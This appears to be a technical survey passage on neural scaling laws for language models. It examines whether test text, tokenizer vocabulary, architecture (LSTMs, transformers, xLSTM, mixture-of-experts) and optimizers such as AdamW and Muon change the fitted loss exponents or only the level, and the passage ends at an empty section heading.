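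Held and colleagues also tested the models on written English from ten countries or regions, and the differences were much smaller. Relative to the loss on American text, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss on Canadian text by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, but raised it by 0.3 to 0.8 per cent on Nigerian text and by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent on Sri Lankan text. The results were similar for all three training collections. Loss tended to fall faster with compute for places with more English speakers online (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84), probably because the training text contained more of their writing.

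These differences do not establish that $\gamma$ depends on the test text, because Held and colleagues fitted power laws without a floor. The slope of total loss is $\gamma$ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, and that share can easily differ between texts. If $\gamma$ were 0.2 for all the exam questions, reducible shares averaging 49 per cent for science and 73 per cent for humanities would produce the two slopes. For the national varieties of English, a widening of 0.9 per cent per tenfold increase corresponds to a difference of 0.004 in the slope. If $\gamma$ is 0.178, a difference of about 2 percentage points in the reducible share is enough to explain it.

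A related method, loss-to-loss prediction, compares two losses directly. Suppose that the same series of models has loss $L_1$ on one text and $L_2$ on another, and that each follows its own law in compute:

$$L_1 - E_1 = K_1 C^{-\gamma_1}, \qquad L_2 - E_2 = K_2 C^{-\gamma_2}$$

Solving the first equation for $C$ and substituting it into the second gives

$$L_2 - E_2 = K\,(L_1 - E_1)^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\gamma_2}{\gamma_1}$$

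If the two texts share an exponent, $\kappa$ is 1, and a plot of one loss against the other is a straight line. The relation between the losses does not include compute, so an error in counting operations affects neither the plot nor $\kappa$. An analyst can also use this relation to extend a scaling law to a new test text after measuring a few existing models on that text.

However, $\kappa$ still depends on the two floors. If both were zero, the exam results above would give a $\kappa$ of about 1.5, but with the reducible shares from the example, $\kappa$ would be 1.

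The loss floor $E$ is hardest to estimate on texts unlike the training data, where a change in exponent would also be most interesting. In the QualityPajama appendix, the fitted $E$ collapsed in 92 to 100 per cent of cases for code, foreign languages and academic papers, but in at most 23 per cent for books, film subtitles and web pages. In an extreme case, Ardalani and colleagues trained on filtered web text and tested on mathematics. The fitted $E$ was zero however many runs they included, and $\alpha$ was unstable in about two thirds of the fits.

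The standard formula may be wrong for such pairs of texts. Ardalani and colleagues also tried letting the size coefficient $A$ change with the amount of training data. With more training data, $A$ grew on mathematics, code and foreign languages but shrank on general English. This would mean that more training on dissimilar text can partly work against a model's performance on a specialised test. They eventually preferred the simpler formula with the stabilised floor because it did about as well with fewer constants.

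### Units and vocabularies

Researchers who use different tokenizers often report loss in bits per byte, as Held and colleagues do. The conversion is simple. If the test text has an average of $r$ bytes per token, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{r \ln 2}$$

This rescales $E$, $A$ and $B$ without changing the exponents, just as converting from nats to bits does. Measuring the training data in bytes instead of tokens only multiplies $B$ by another constant. The table shows the refitted Chinchilla law after conversion, assuming four bytes per token.

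| Constant | Nats per token, data in tokens | Bits per byte, data in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.817 | 0.655 |
| $A$ | 482 | 174 |
| $B$ | 2,085 | 1,249 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| $\beta$ | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.178 | 0.178 |

Replacing the tokenizer before training is a larger change. A bigger vocabulary usually includes longer pieces of text, so the same book becomes fewer tokens and $D$ falls. Each token then carries more information, which raises $E$ measured in nats per token, even though the book is no harder to predict. The embedding matrix and the head also grow, which raises $N$. Converting to bytes removes the first two effects, which are changes of unit. The growth in $N$ can alter the measured exponent because it affects small models more than large ones.

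This effect is strong in the QualityPajama models, whose tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The embeddings and the head account for 84 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model, which has 176 million, and 12 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model. From the smallest model to the largest, the rest of the network grows by a factor of 258, but the total parameter count grows by a factor of only 46.

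Suppose that the size penalty depends only on the rest of the network and falls with its size to the power 0.30. An analyst who counts all parameters would find an average exponent of 0.43 over this range, because the same fall in loss is spread over a smaller increase in $N$. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the total would grow by a factor of 115 and the exponent would be 0.35. Two laboratories whose models learned equally well could therefore report values of $\alpha$ that differ by 0.08 because of their vocabularies. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, since the embeddings must contribute something to the predictions. Vocabulary size cannot explain differences among the QualityPajama datasets, which share a tokenizer, but it is a reason not to compare their $\alpha$ with values from studies that used smaller vocabularies.

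The allocation exponent also depends on whether the parameter count includes the embeddings, as the corrections to the Kaplan study showed. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When they counted the embeddings, the best model size and token count grew at nearly the same rate, but the allocation exponent for the same runs was 0.742 when they left the embeddings out.

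The vocabulary could also affect learning itself. Developers already use scaling laws to choose vocabulary sizes, and Held and colleagues cite Tao and colleagues as an example. If the best vocabulary size grows with the model, a fixed vocabulary will suit some models in a scaling ladder better than others, and the ladder's exponent will differ from that of a ladder that adjusts the vocabulary at each model size. Detecting this effect would require training complete ladders with different vocabularies and comparing their losses in bits per byte against the compute actually used.

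Byte-level models are the extreme case. Their vocabulary has about 256 symbols, so almost none of their parameters are in the embeddings. If a tokenizer averages four bytes per token, a byte-level model of the same size takes four times as many steps, and about four times the compute, to process the same text. If it learned exactly as much from that text, it would need four times the compute to reach any given loss. Its line on a plot of reducible loss against compute would then be parallel to the tokenized model's, with the same $\gamma$. The actual increase may be less than fourfold, because the extra computation could help the model learn more from the same text. Some byte-level designs group bytes into patches and run the largest part of the network once per patch. Such a design changes the exponent only if its compute multiplier relative to an ordinary tokenizer keeps growing or shrinking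 as the models get larger.

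## Does a better architecture change the exponent or only the level?

The usual answer is that a better architecture lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) gave this view its first broad support in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained two kinds of recurrent word-prediction model, which read text one word at a time, on between 0.1 and 40 per cent of a billion-word dataset, and searched for the best model size for each amount of text. Loss fell as a power of the amount of text, with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.0656, for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and recurrent highway networks. Two quite different speech recognisers also shared an exponent, 0.299. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

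Their exponents relate loss to data, though, and equal data exponents don't guarantee equal compute exponents. The size of the best two-layer LSTM grew as the amount of text to the power 0.69, and that of the best four-layer LSTM as the power 0.78. If compute is proportional to model size times text, total loss falls with compute with exponents of 0.0656/1.69 = 0.039 and 0.0656/1.78 = 0.037. With each tenfold increase in compute, the four-layer design would then fall another 13 per cent behind in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

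The second basis for the common view is a finding about the shape of transformers. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while holding the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. The loss of a wide model with 6 layers was within 3 per cent of that of a narrower one with 48. That difference can still matter in practice, since at their total-loss slope of 0.050, making up 3 per cent takes about 1.8 times the compute. But shape seemed to affect only the level, and Liu and Gore extend this conclusion to architectural details in general.

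### Why a small difference in exponent matters

Suppose two designs train on the same text with the same tokenizer, so that they share the floor $E$. The stronger design has a reducible loss of $K_1 C^{-g_1}$ and the weaker one $K_2 C^{-g_2}$. Let $C'$ be the compute that the weaker design needs to match the stronger one at compute $C$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$K_2\,(C')^{-g_2} = K_1\,C^{-g_1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{K_2}{K_1}\right)^{1/g_2} C^{\,g_1/g_2 - 1}$$

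The left side of the result is the compute multiplier, which is constant only if $g_1 = g_2$. With $g_1 = 0.178$ and $g_2 = 0.155$, the power of $C$ is 0.148, so the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.4 for each tenfold increase in compute and nearly eightfold over a millionfold increase. Plotting the multiplier against the weaker design's compute instead gives a power of $1 - g_2/g_1$, which means growth by a factor of about 1.35 for each tenfold increase.

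### Old recurrent networks against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training three designs at several small sizes on C4 web text. Their modern transformer had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. A "retro" transformer undid four post-2017 changes to the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. The third design was a one-layer LSTM with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, of a kind available in 2012.

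For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using short runs with 5 per cent of the Chinchilla token budget. They fitted a power law to the best rates and used it to set the rate in the full runs, which had 40 tokens per parameter. They then took the lowest loss across all the training curves at each amount of compute from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the result.

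| Design | Loss exponent | 95% interval | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | ±0.000 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | ±0.000 | 74.9 |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | ±0.001 | 39.7 |

The modern transformer has an exponent of 0.093 and the LSTM has one of 0.067, so the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute at equal loss grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

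Gundlach and colleagues regard the transformer's newer components as changes of level because the retro transformer's exponent is so close to the modern one. Taken at face value, the confidence intervals rule out equal exponents here too, and a gap of 0.004 would make the multiplier grow by 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. But the intervals cover only scatter around the fitted line. The points come from a limited number of training curves and aren't independent, and Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the loss floor and the dataset. The gap between the LSTM's exponent and the modern transformer's is more than six times as large as the gap between the two transformers.

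They also changed the newer components one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalizing before each layer's main computation instead of after it reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. Rotary position encoding, which represents a token's position by rotating its internal vectors, reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The factor was 1.17 for a gated activation function called SwiGLU, 1.09 for a simpler normalization formula, and less than 1.05 for the choice of learning-rate schedule.

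The gains from the four reverted components multiply to 3.55, but the fitted lines for the modern and retro ladders imply a combined gain of only 1.33, so the separate improvements seem to overlap. The size of the overlap is uncertain because the individual training curves give a combined gain of 2.7. The one-component tests behind the 3.55 figure used a single model size, so they can't show by themselves whether the exponent changes. The evidence on exponents comes from the retro ladder, where opposite shifts in the exponent from two components could have cancelled out.

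Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that progress since the LSTM reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 at that budget. The move to transformers, with parameters and data split as Kaplan's group advised, accounts for a factor of 352. Correcting the split multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, most of which is an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the total comes from the first two changes, whose benefit grows with compute. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the whole gain between 2012 and 2023 as a factor of 22,000, with no dependence on scale.

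The extrapolated total depends heavily on the gap between the exponents. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25 per cent while holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed.

When an architecture's compute saving grows with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the saving relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year in the paper's extrapolation, while the saving relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. A forecast that extended the 63 per cent rate would attribute to new algorithms a gain that comes from growth in compute.

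### A modern recurrent network

If reading text one token at a time caused the LSTM's shallow slope, newer recurrent designs should have shallow slopes too. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a training sequence in parallel. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered web text, using $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each.

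xLSTM had clearly lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget, but almost the same slope. At 22 tokens per parameter, total loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050 for the transformers and 0.047 for xLSTM. At ratios from 44 to 550, the exponents were 0.047 to 0.049 for the transformers and 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM. These fits have no floor, so they don't measure $\gamma$, but they cover more than four orders of magnitude in compute.

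The small difference that remains would shrink xLSTM's advantage by about 13 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, and the compute used by attention may explain that difference. Attention lets each token draw on all the earlier ones, so it takes more compute per token on long sequences. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation count, it adds a fraction $n_{\text{ctx}}/12d$ to the compute of a model of width $d$ on sequences of $n_{\text{ctx}}$ tokens. At the 8,192 tokens that Beck and colleagues used, this is 89 per cent for a width of 768 and 17 per cent for a width of 4,096. Because the fraction falls as width grows, a transformer's compute grows a little more slowly than its size suggests, which steepens its curve. By a rough calculation over their range of sizes, this effect raises a slope of 0.047 to nearly 0.050.

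Beck and colleagues found another sign that the difference comes from how much compute each design uses. When they plotted loss against model size for the compute-optimal models, both designs fell close to one line. Because xLSTM uses less compute per parameter, the same amount of compute can train a larger model.

They also fitted the coupled law, which raises the sum of the size and data penalties to a power. Their constants for xLSTM imply a $\gamma$ of 0.08 to 0.09, within the range of 0.07 to 0.11 from Videau and colleagues' coupled fits on other grids. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't seem to give a language model a shallower curve. Something more specific to the one-layer LSTM's design or training held it back.

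### Other designs for language

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Contrary to the common view, they found that the rate of improvement differed greatly between designs, with the plain transformer improving fastest. The table shows five of the designs. The GLU transformer has gated activation functions, and the MLP-Mixer replaces attention in part of the network with a simpler way of mixing tokens. The Performer approximates attention with less computation. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and so uses only a small fraction of its parameters on any one token.

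| Design | Growth in FLOPs, smallest to largest model | Loss, smallest to largest | Reported slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53 times | 2.47 to 1.49 | 0.54 |
| GLU transformer | 48 times | 2.35 to 1.49 | 0.49 |
| MLP-Mixer | 13 times | 2.15 to 1.61 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 29 times | 2.88 to 2.16 | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | 13 times | 2.01 to 1.62 | 0.23 |

The reported slopes measure how many nats the loss falls per tenfold increase in FLOPs, so they are not power-law exponents. A straight line fitted to the transformer's published losses on that scale reproduces its reported slope of 0.54. A design that starts with a lower loss has less room to improve, so its slope looks shallower even if its exponent is the same. Every model also trained for the same 524,288 updates, so compute grew only because the networks got larger. The comparison therefore bears more on the model-size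 exponent $\alpha$ than on $\gamma$.

The Switch Transformer shows that the slopes can mislead. It improved slightly faster than the plain transformer over nearly the same range of losses. Its loss fell from 2.01 to 1.56 while its FLOPs grew 7.1 times, whereas the plain transformer needed 9.3 times as many FLOPs to go from 2.02 to 1.61. The Switch Transformer's low overall slope comes largely from its biggest model, which had a higher loss than one with about half its FLOPs. Tay and colleagues say that they scaled this model poorly and advise readers to discount it. It also had 128 experts where the smaller ones had 32, so it differed from them in design as well as size.

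The Performer is a better candidate for a real difference in exponent. Based on interpolation between the published losses, its second-smallest model needed about 2.7 times as many FLOPs as a transformer with the same loss, and its largest needed about 13 times as many. If the exponents were equal, the Performer's curve should have been steeper, because its loss was higher throughout and so a larger share of it was reducible. But this pattern comes from four models over a 29-fold range, and all the designs used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule.

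The GLU transformer had a lower loss than the plain transformer at the smallest size and the same loss at the largest, where their FLOPs were almost equal. But the smallest GLU model had 26 million parameters, compared with 16 million for the smallest plain model, so these results are not good evidence that GLU changes either the exponent or the coefficient.

From the literature they reviewed, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models reduce training compute by up to about a factor of 2. They treat this factor as constant, but they did not train such models. Whether the exponent changes may depend on how developers scale the number of experts. If the number stays fixed, the ratio of total parameters to those used on each token changes little, so we would expect the coefficient to change rather than the exponent. If developers add experts as compute grows, total parameters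 grow faster than those used on each token, and the measured compute exponent could rise. Gundlach and colleagues mention newer recipes of this kind as a possible source of gains that grow with scale.

### Designs for images and molecules

Outside language, there is better evidence that design can change an exponent. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of fully connected layers, with no built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of the input belong together. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) reports training networks of this kind with 9 to 124 million parameters on up to 12 million images. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.35 and the best number of examples as compute to the power 0.65, whereas both exponents are about 0.5 for text transformers. The paper's explanation is that a network with weaker assumptions needs more examples.

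But the comparison changes the data and the error measure along with the architecture, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the design on either the exponent or the level. The same family of perceptrons had compute exponents of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.35 on different image tests, so the task alone can shift the exponent by more than any gap between language-model designs. The experiments show that power laws hold for perceptrons too, but they were small. By the $6ND$ rule, training the largest network on all the images for the longest time would take about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP.

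*Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on neural force fields, which are networks that predict the forces on atoms. Some of these networks are equivariant, meaning that if a molecule is rotated, the predicted forces rotate with it. Building in this symmetry, which matches the task, changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. The result refutes the idea that a neural network's architecture only ever changes the level, but it doesn't show that a better text model would have a better exponent, because language has no exact symmetry as obvious as rotation.

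### Could poor tuning produce a shallow slope?

Barkeshli and colleagues point out that every measured scaling law depends on a search over settings for a particular optimizer. If the search finds better settings for small models than for large ones, the large models' losses are higher than they could be and the line looks too shallow. Hestness and colleagues saw this happen in their recurrent networks. Losses on the larger datasets drifted above the power law, and retuning the batch size and learning rate closed much of the gap.

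Very little mistuning would be enough to create the gap in exponents between the LSTM and the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, so the LSTM fit covers only about one order of magnitude of compute. Over that range, an exponent of 0.093 instead of 0.067 would lower the LSTM's final loss by only about 0.17 nats. The fitted line doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until roughly $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, which suggests that the reported multiplier of 29 is an extrapolation.

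A single setting can have a larger effect than that. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM line, reducing loss by 0.6 nats takes about eight times the compute, which is as large as the transformer's whole advantage at a loss of 5.3.

Two features of the set-up may also have handicapped the LSTM. First, training propagated its error back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could attend to the whole 128-token sequence. Second, widening the LSTM mostly added embedding parameters. An LSTM layer of width $d$ has about $8d^2$ parameters, while the matrix shared by the embedding and output head has $50{,}257d$. At the largest width, 384, the recurrent layer holds 1.2 million of the 20.5 million parameters, or 6 per cent. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters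 lie outside the embeddings. The two ladders therefore scale different parts of the network, and parameter-counting problems of this kind distorted the exponents in the Kaplan study.

Gundlach and colleagues anticipated much of the objection. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every scale and had an even lower exponent. Their transformer exponent agrees with Porian and colleagues' range of 0.092 to 0.106, and varying the floor from 1.6 to 2.2 had relatively little effect on the fitted exponents. They also cite Droppo and Elibol, who found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in a model of speech sounds. But they acknowledge that there is little published work on scaling LSTMs, and that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's curve.

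The xLSTM comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because its runs cover a much wider range and the slopes agree. Mistuning could produce that agreement only if it affected both designs equally at every size or offset a real difference. But the shared training recipe came from the xLSTM project, so part of xLSTM's lower loss may come from settings that suit it better.

A series of LSTM training runs extending to larger compute budgets could settle the disagreement about the LSTM's exponent. Extrapolating from the fitted loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the reducible loss at $10^{19}$ FLOP would be 2.12 nats if the exponent is 0.067 and 1.77 nats if it is 0.093, the same as the transformer's. This difference is easily large enough to detect, but the experiment would need a full hyperparameter search near the largest budget, because a badly tuned LSTM could have a loss of 2.12 nats even if its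 true exponent were 0.093.

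## Does the optimizer change the exponent?

A badly chosen learning rate can flatten a design's curve, as may have happened with the LSTM. Replacing the whole optimizer could have a larger effect, since the learning rate is only one of its settings. Two papers disagree on whether the optimizer changes the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured much steeper exponents for newer optimizers in a simplified model of learning. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained real language models and preferred a law in which all optimizers share the same exponents.

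### What an optimizer does

After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its gradient. This works badly when the loss is far more sensitive in some directions than in others, because a step small enough to avoid overshooting in the sensitive directions makes almost no progress in the rest. Preconditioning rescales the gradient before each step to make progress more even across directions.

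AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each parameter separately, dividing a running average of its gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. Muon and Shampoo instead treat all the parameters in a layer's weight matrix together. Any gradient matrix can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the gradient in each. Muon steps along $UV^{\top}$, which gives every direction the same strength. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by inverse roots of $GG^{\top}$ and $G^{\top}G$, averaged over past updates. Without the averaging, it takes the same step as Muon:

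$$(GG^{\top})^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1/4} = U\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^{\top} = UV^{\top}$$

SOAP runs Adam along the directions that Shampoo identifies, and Scion is a relative of Muon that also constrains the size of the update.

### Steeper exponents in a simplified model

Ramani and Jain used random-feature regression, in which a network's hidden units keep their random initial values and training adjusts only the weights that combine their outputs. The inputs were lists of 1,000 random numbers, the $i$-th with a variance of $i^{-(1+s)}$, so a larger $s$ concentrates the variation in fewer directions. They take $s \approx 1$ as typical of language. They trained networks of 25 to 5,000 units for 2,000 steps each to imitate a fixed target network, then fitted $L \propto N^{-\alpha}$, without a floor, to the five largest sizes. The table shows four of their five methods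 at $s = 1$.

| Method | Stands in for | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | | 0.118 | ±0.066 |
| Separate rescaling of each weight | AdamW | 0.163 | ±0.069 |
| Partial matrix rescaling | Muon | 0.308 | ±0.026 |
| Full matrix rescaling (natural gradient) | Shampoo | 0.314 | ±0.023 |

The paper's main exponents are 0.31 for the natural gradient and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. The comparison between its stand-ins for Muon and AdamW is more relevant to language models, and the gap there is still large, with exponents of 0.308 for Muon's stand-in and 0.163 for AdamW's.

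Ramani and Jain attribute the gap to how fast each method learns along each direction. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent has covered a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^T$ of the distance along a direction of strength $\lambda_i$. When $\lambda_i$ is tiny, this fraction stays near zero. The natural gradient replaces $\lambda_i$ with 1, so all directions converge at the same rate. Larger networks have more weak directions, and gradient descent leaves more of them unlearned. With a flatter spectrum ($s = 0.25$), the difference between the two exponents shrinks from 0.195 to 0.055.

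On this account, the natural gradient gives a steeper exponent because gradient descent has not finished training. Gradient descent would eventually reach the solution that the natural gradient computes directly, since both minimise the same squared error. Ramani and Jain acknowledge in an appendix that the limited number of steps explains part of their gap, and their figures suggest that it explains nearly all of it. At 5,000 units, the loss under gradient descent was about 86 per cent above the lowest attainable at that size. If the loss at 200 units was close to the lowest attainable there, this excess alone would lower the exponent by $\ln 1.86/\ln 25 \approx 0.19$.

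Language-model training also stops well before convergence, so an exponent measured before convergence could still matter. But developers train larger models for longer, while every network in this experiment trained for 2,000 steps. Language models also learn their features, which may even out the directions even if the optimizer does not. The experiment varied only width, had no attention or depth, and used a version of Muon without momentum. Ramani and Jain call the transfer to large language models an open question. They also point out that a lasting difference in exponent would make Muon's advantage over AdamW grow with model size, and the evidence for that is poor.

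### Shared exponents for five optimizers

Volkova and colleagues compared AdamW, Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP in more than 250 runs. They trained two transformer designs, OLMo and Llama, each on its own text. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. They first fitted the standard law to each optimizer's results separately. The last column below is calculated from the constants in these fits.

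| Optimizer | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $E$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.16 |
| Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.80 | 0.14 |

Taken literally, the fits give AdamW the steepest curve, the reverse of the ordering in the random-feature model. But the fitted floors differ by 0.31 nats, and the exponents rise and fall with them, as they would if a higher floor were being offset by a larger exponent. Volkova and colleagues refitted each law after leaving out one run at a time. This typically moved $\alpha$ by 0.01 to 0.05 and $\beta$ by 0.03 to 0.08. With about 25 runs per optimizer, the standard errors would be nearly five times as large as these shifts, enough to account for most of the differences in the table.

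They therefore proposed a law with the same five constants for every optimizer and two factors specific to each:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}$$

They fit $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the AdamW runs, then hold them fixed and fit only $\rho_N$ and $\rho_D$ for each other optimizer. An optimizer with $\rho_D = 2$ needs half as much training text as AdamW to get the same benefit from data. Since compute is proportional to $ND$, the compute multiplier over AdamW is $\rho_N\rho_D$ at every budget.

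| Optimizer | OLMo: $\rho_N$ | OLMo: $\rho_D$ | OLMo: multiplier | Llama: $\rho_N$ | Llama: $\rho_D$ | Llama: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.6 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.1 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.7 |

Almost all the gain is in the use of data. Volkova and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to models below 1 billion parameters and predicting the losses of the largest models. For every optimizer, shared exponents cut the squared prediction error by more than half compared with separate fits. Separate exponents therefore failed a test close to the held-out one needed to support a claim that exponents differ between optimizers.

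One limit of this test is that the largest OLMo model is only twice the size of the next one down. The shared law also fits the existing runs worse, with errors of $0.4$ to $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ compared with just over $10^{-5}$ for the separate fits. Fitting two constants instead of five inevitably increases the error, but the size of this gap suggests that the shared law misses something systematic. Any error in AdamW's poorly determined exponents also carries over to the shared law. The safest reading is that these runs cannot support separate exponents, which does not show that the exponents are equal.

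The paper's theory does not predict equal exponents either. For a simple quadratic loss, Volkova and colleagues show that the error left by unfinished training falls as $k^{-\omega}$ after $k$ steps of gradient descent, and as $k^{-(\omega+1)}$ with an accelerated version. To reconcile this with the shared exponent in their law, they assume that theoretical losses convert to measured ones through a power that differs between optimizers. The shared exponent is built into that assumption, so the theory is not evidence for it.

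### A longer memory for the optimizer

Ferbach and colleagues kept AdamW's separate rescaling of each parameter's update but changed how far back the optimizer averages gradients. At its usual setting, AdamW's running average covers roughly the last ten gradients. In their optimizer, ADANA, the weight on the previous average at update $t$ is $1 - 8/(8+t)$, so the average covers about the most recent eighth of training. They argue that the useful signal in language is spread over ever longer stretches of text, which an average of fixed length misses.

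A long memory also accumulates noise. ADANA therefore adds the current gradient to each update and lets the weight on the average grow only as $(1+t)^{0.15}$. When the weight grew in proportion to $t$, training became unstable. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, and ADANA also reduces this decay roughly as $1/t$. Making only this last change to AdamW saved about 10 per cent of compute.

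The optimizer comparison used models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with compute budgets from about $4 \times 10^{16}$ to $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The fits below share a loss floor of 1.04 nats, and the multipliers are calculated from the fitted constants.

| Optimizer | Loss exponent | Multiplier over AdamW, smallest budget | Multiplier over AdamW, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.074 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
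| ADANA | 0.075 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Muon | 0.073 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Ferbach and colleagues describe the difference between optimizers as a consistent vertical shift, with no clear change of exponent. Their fits with two power laws agree, since the exponent for large budgets is 0.030 for both AdamW and ADANA and 0.029 for Muon. But they also report that ADANA's saving grows with scale, to about 40 per cent, while Muon's shrinks. These findings can both be true because a gap of 0.001, which is within the rounding of the published exponents, is enough to raise ADANA's multiplier from 1.2 to 1.4 and lower Muon's from 1.2 to 1.1 over four orders of magnitude of compute.

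### Muon against AdamW as models grow

Other direct comparisons disagree about whether the advantage changes with model size. Qiu, Chen and colleagues summarise the conflict in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). Jingyuan Liu and colleagues found that Muon was twice as efficient as AdamW at every size from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reported an advantage of at most 1.4 times, which fell to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues' own experiments gave about 1.4 at all four sizes they tried, from 190 million to 1.4 billion.

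Wen and colleagues also fitted a separate law to each optimizer. The two laws predict that AdamW will overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters, but this prediction is fragile. With 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses at that size are 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon, a gap smaller than the typical error of either fit. The fitted constants imply a $\gamma$ of 0.100 for AdamW and 0.098 for Muon, so the loss exponents are practically equal. AdamW's predicted loss is lower only because Muon's fitted floor is 0.074 nats higher, even though the training text was the same.

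Two further papers show no sign that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2 nats, whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so a constant gap means that the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's grew slightly. *Muon* (2025), which covers models with mixture-of-experts layers, reports that Muon needed 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's compute and that the saving grew slightly with model size. The largest models are in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), where Muon had the lower loss per training step at all four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but these are diffusion models, which do not predict the next token.

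Most of these multipliers exclude the optimizer's own computation. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison at equal data. At equal training time, however, AdamW was ahead on two small language models, because Muon's update took more than half of Muon's training time. A more efficient implementation of Muon would change the multiplier, but the overhead affects the exponent only if its share of training time changes with scale.

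### How mistuning imitates a change of exponent

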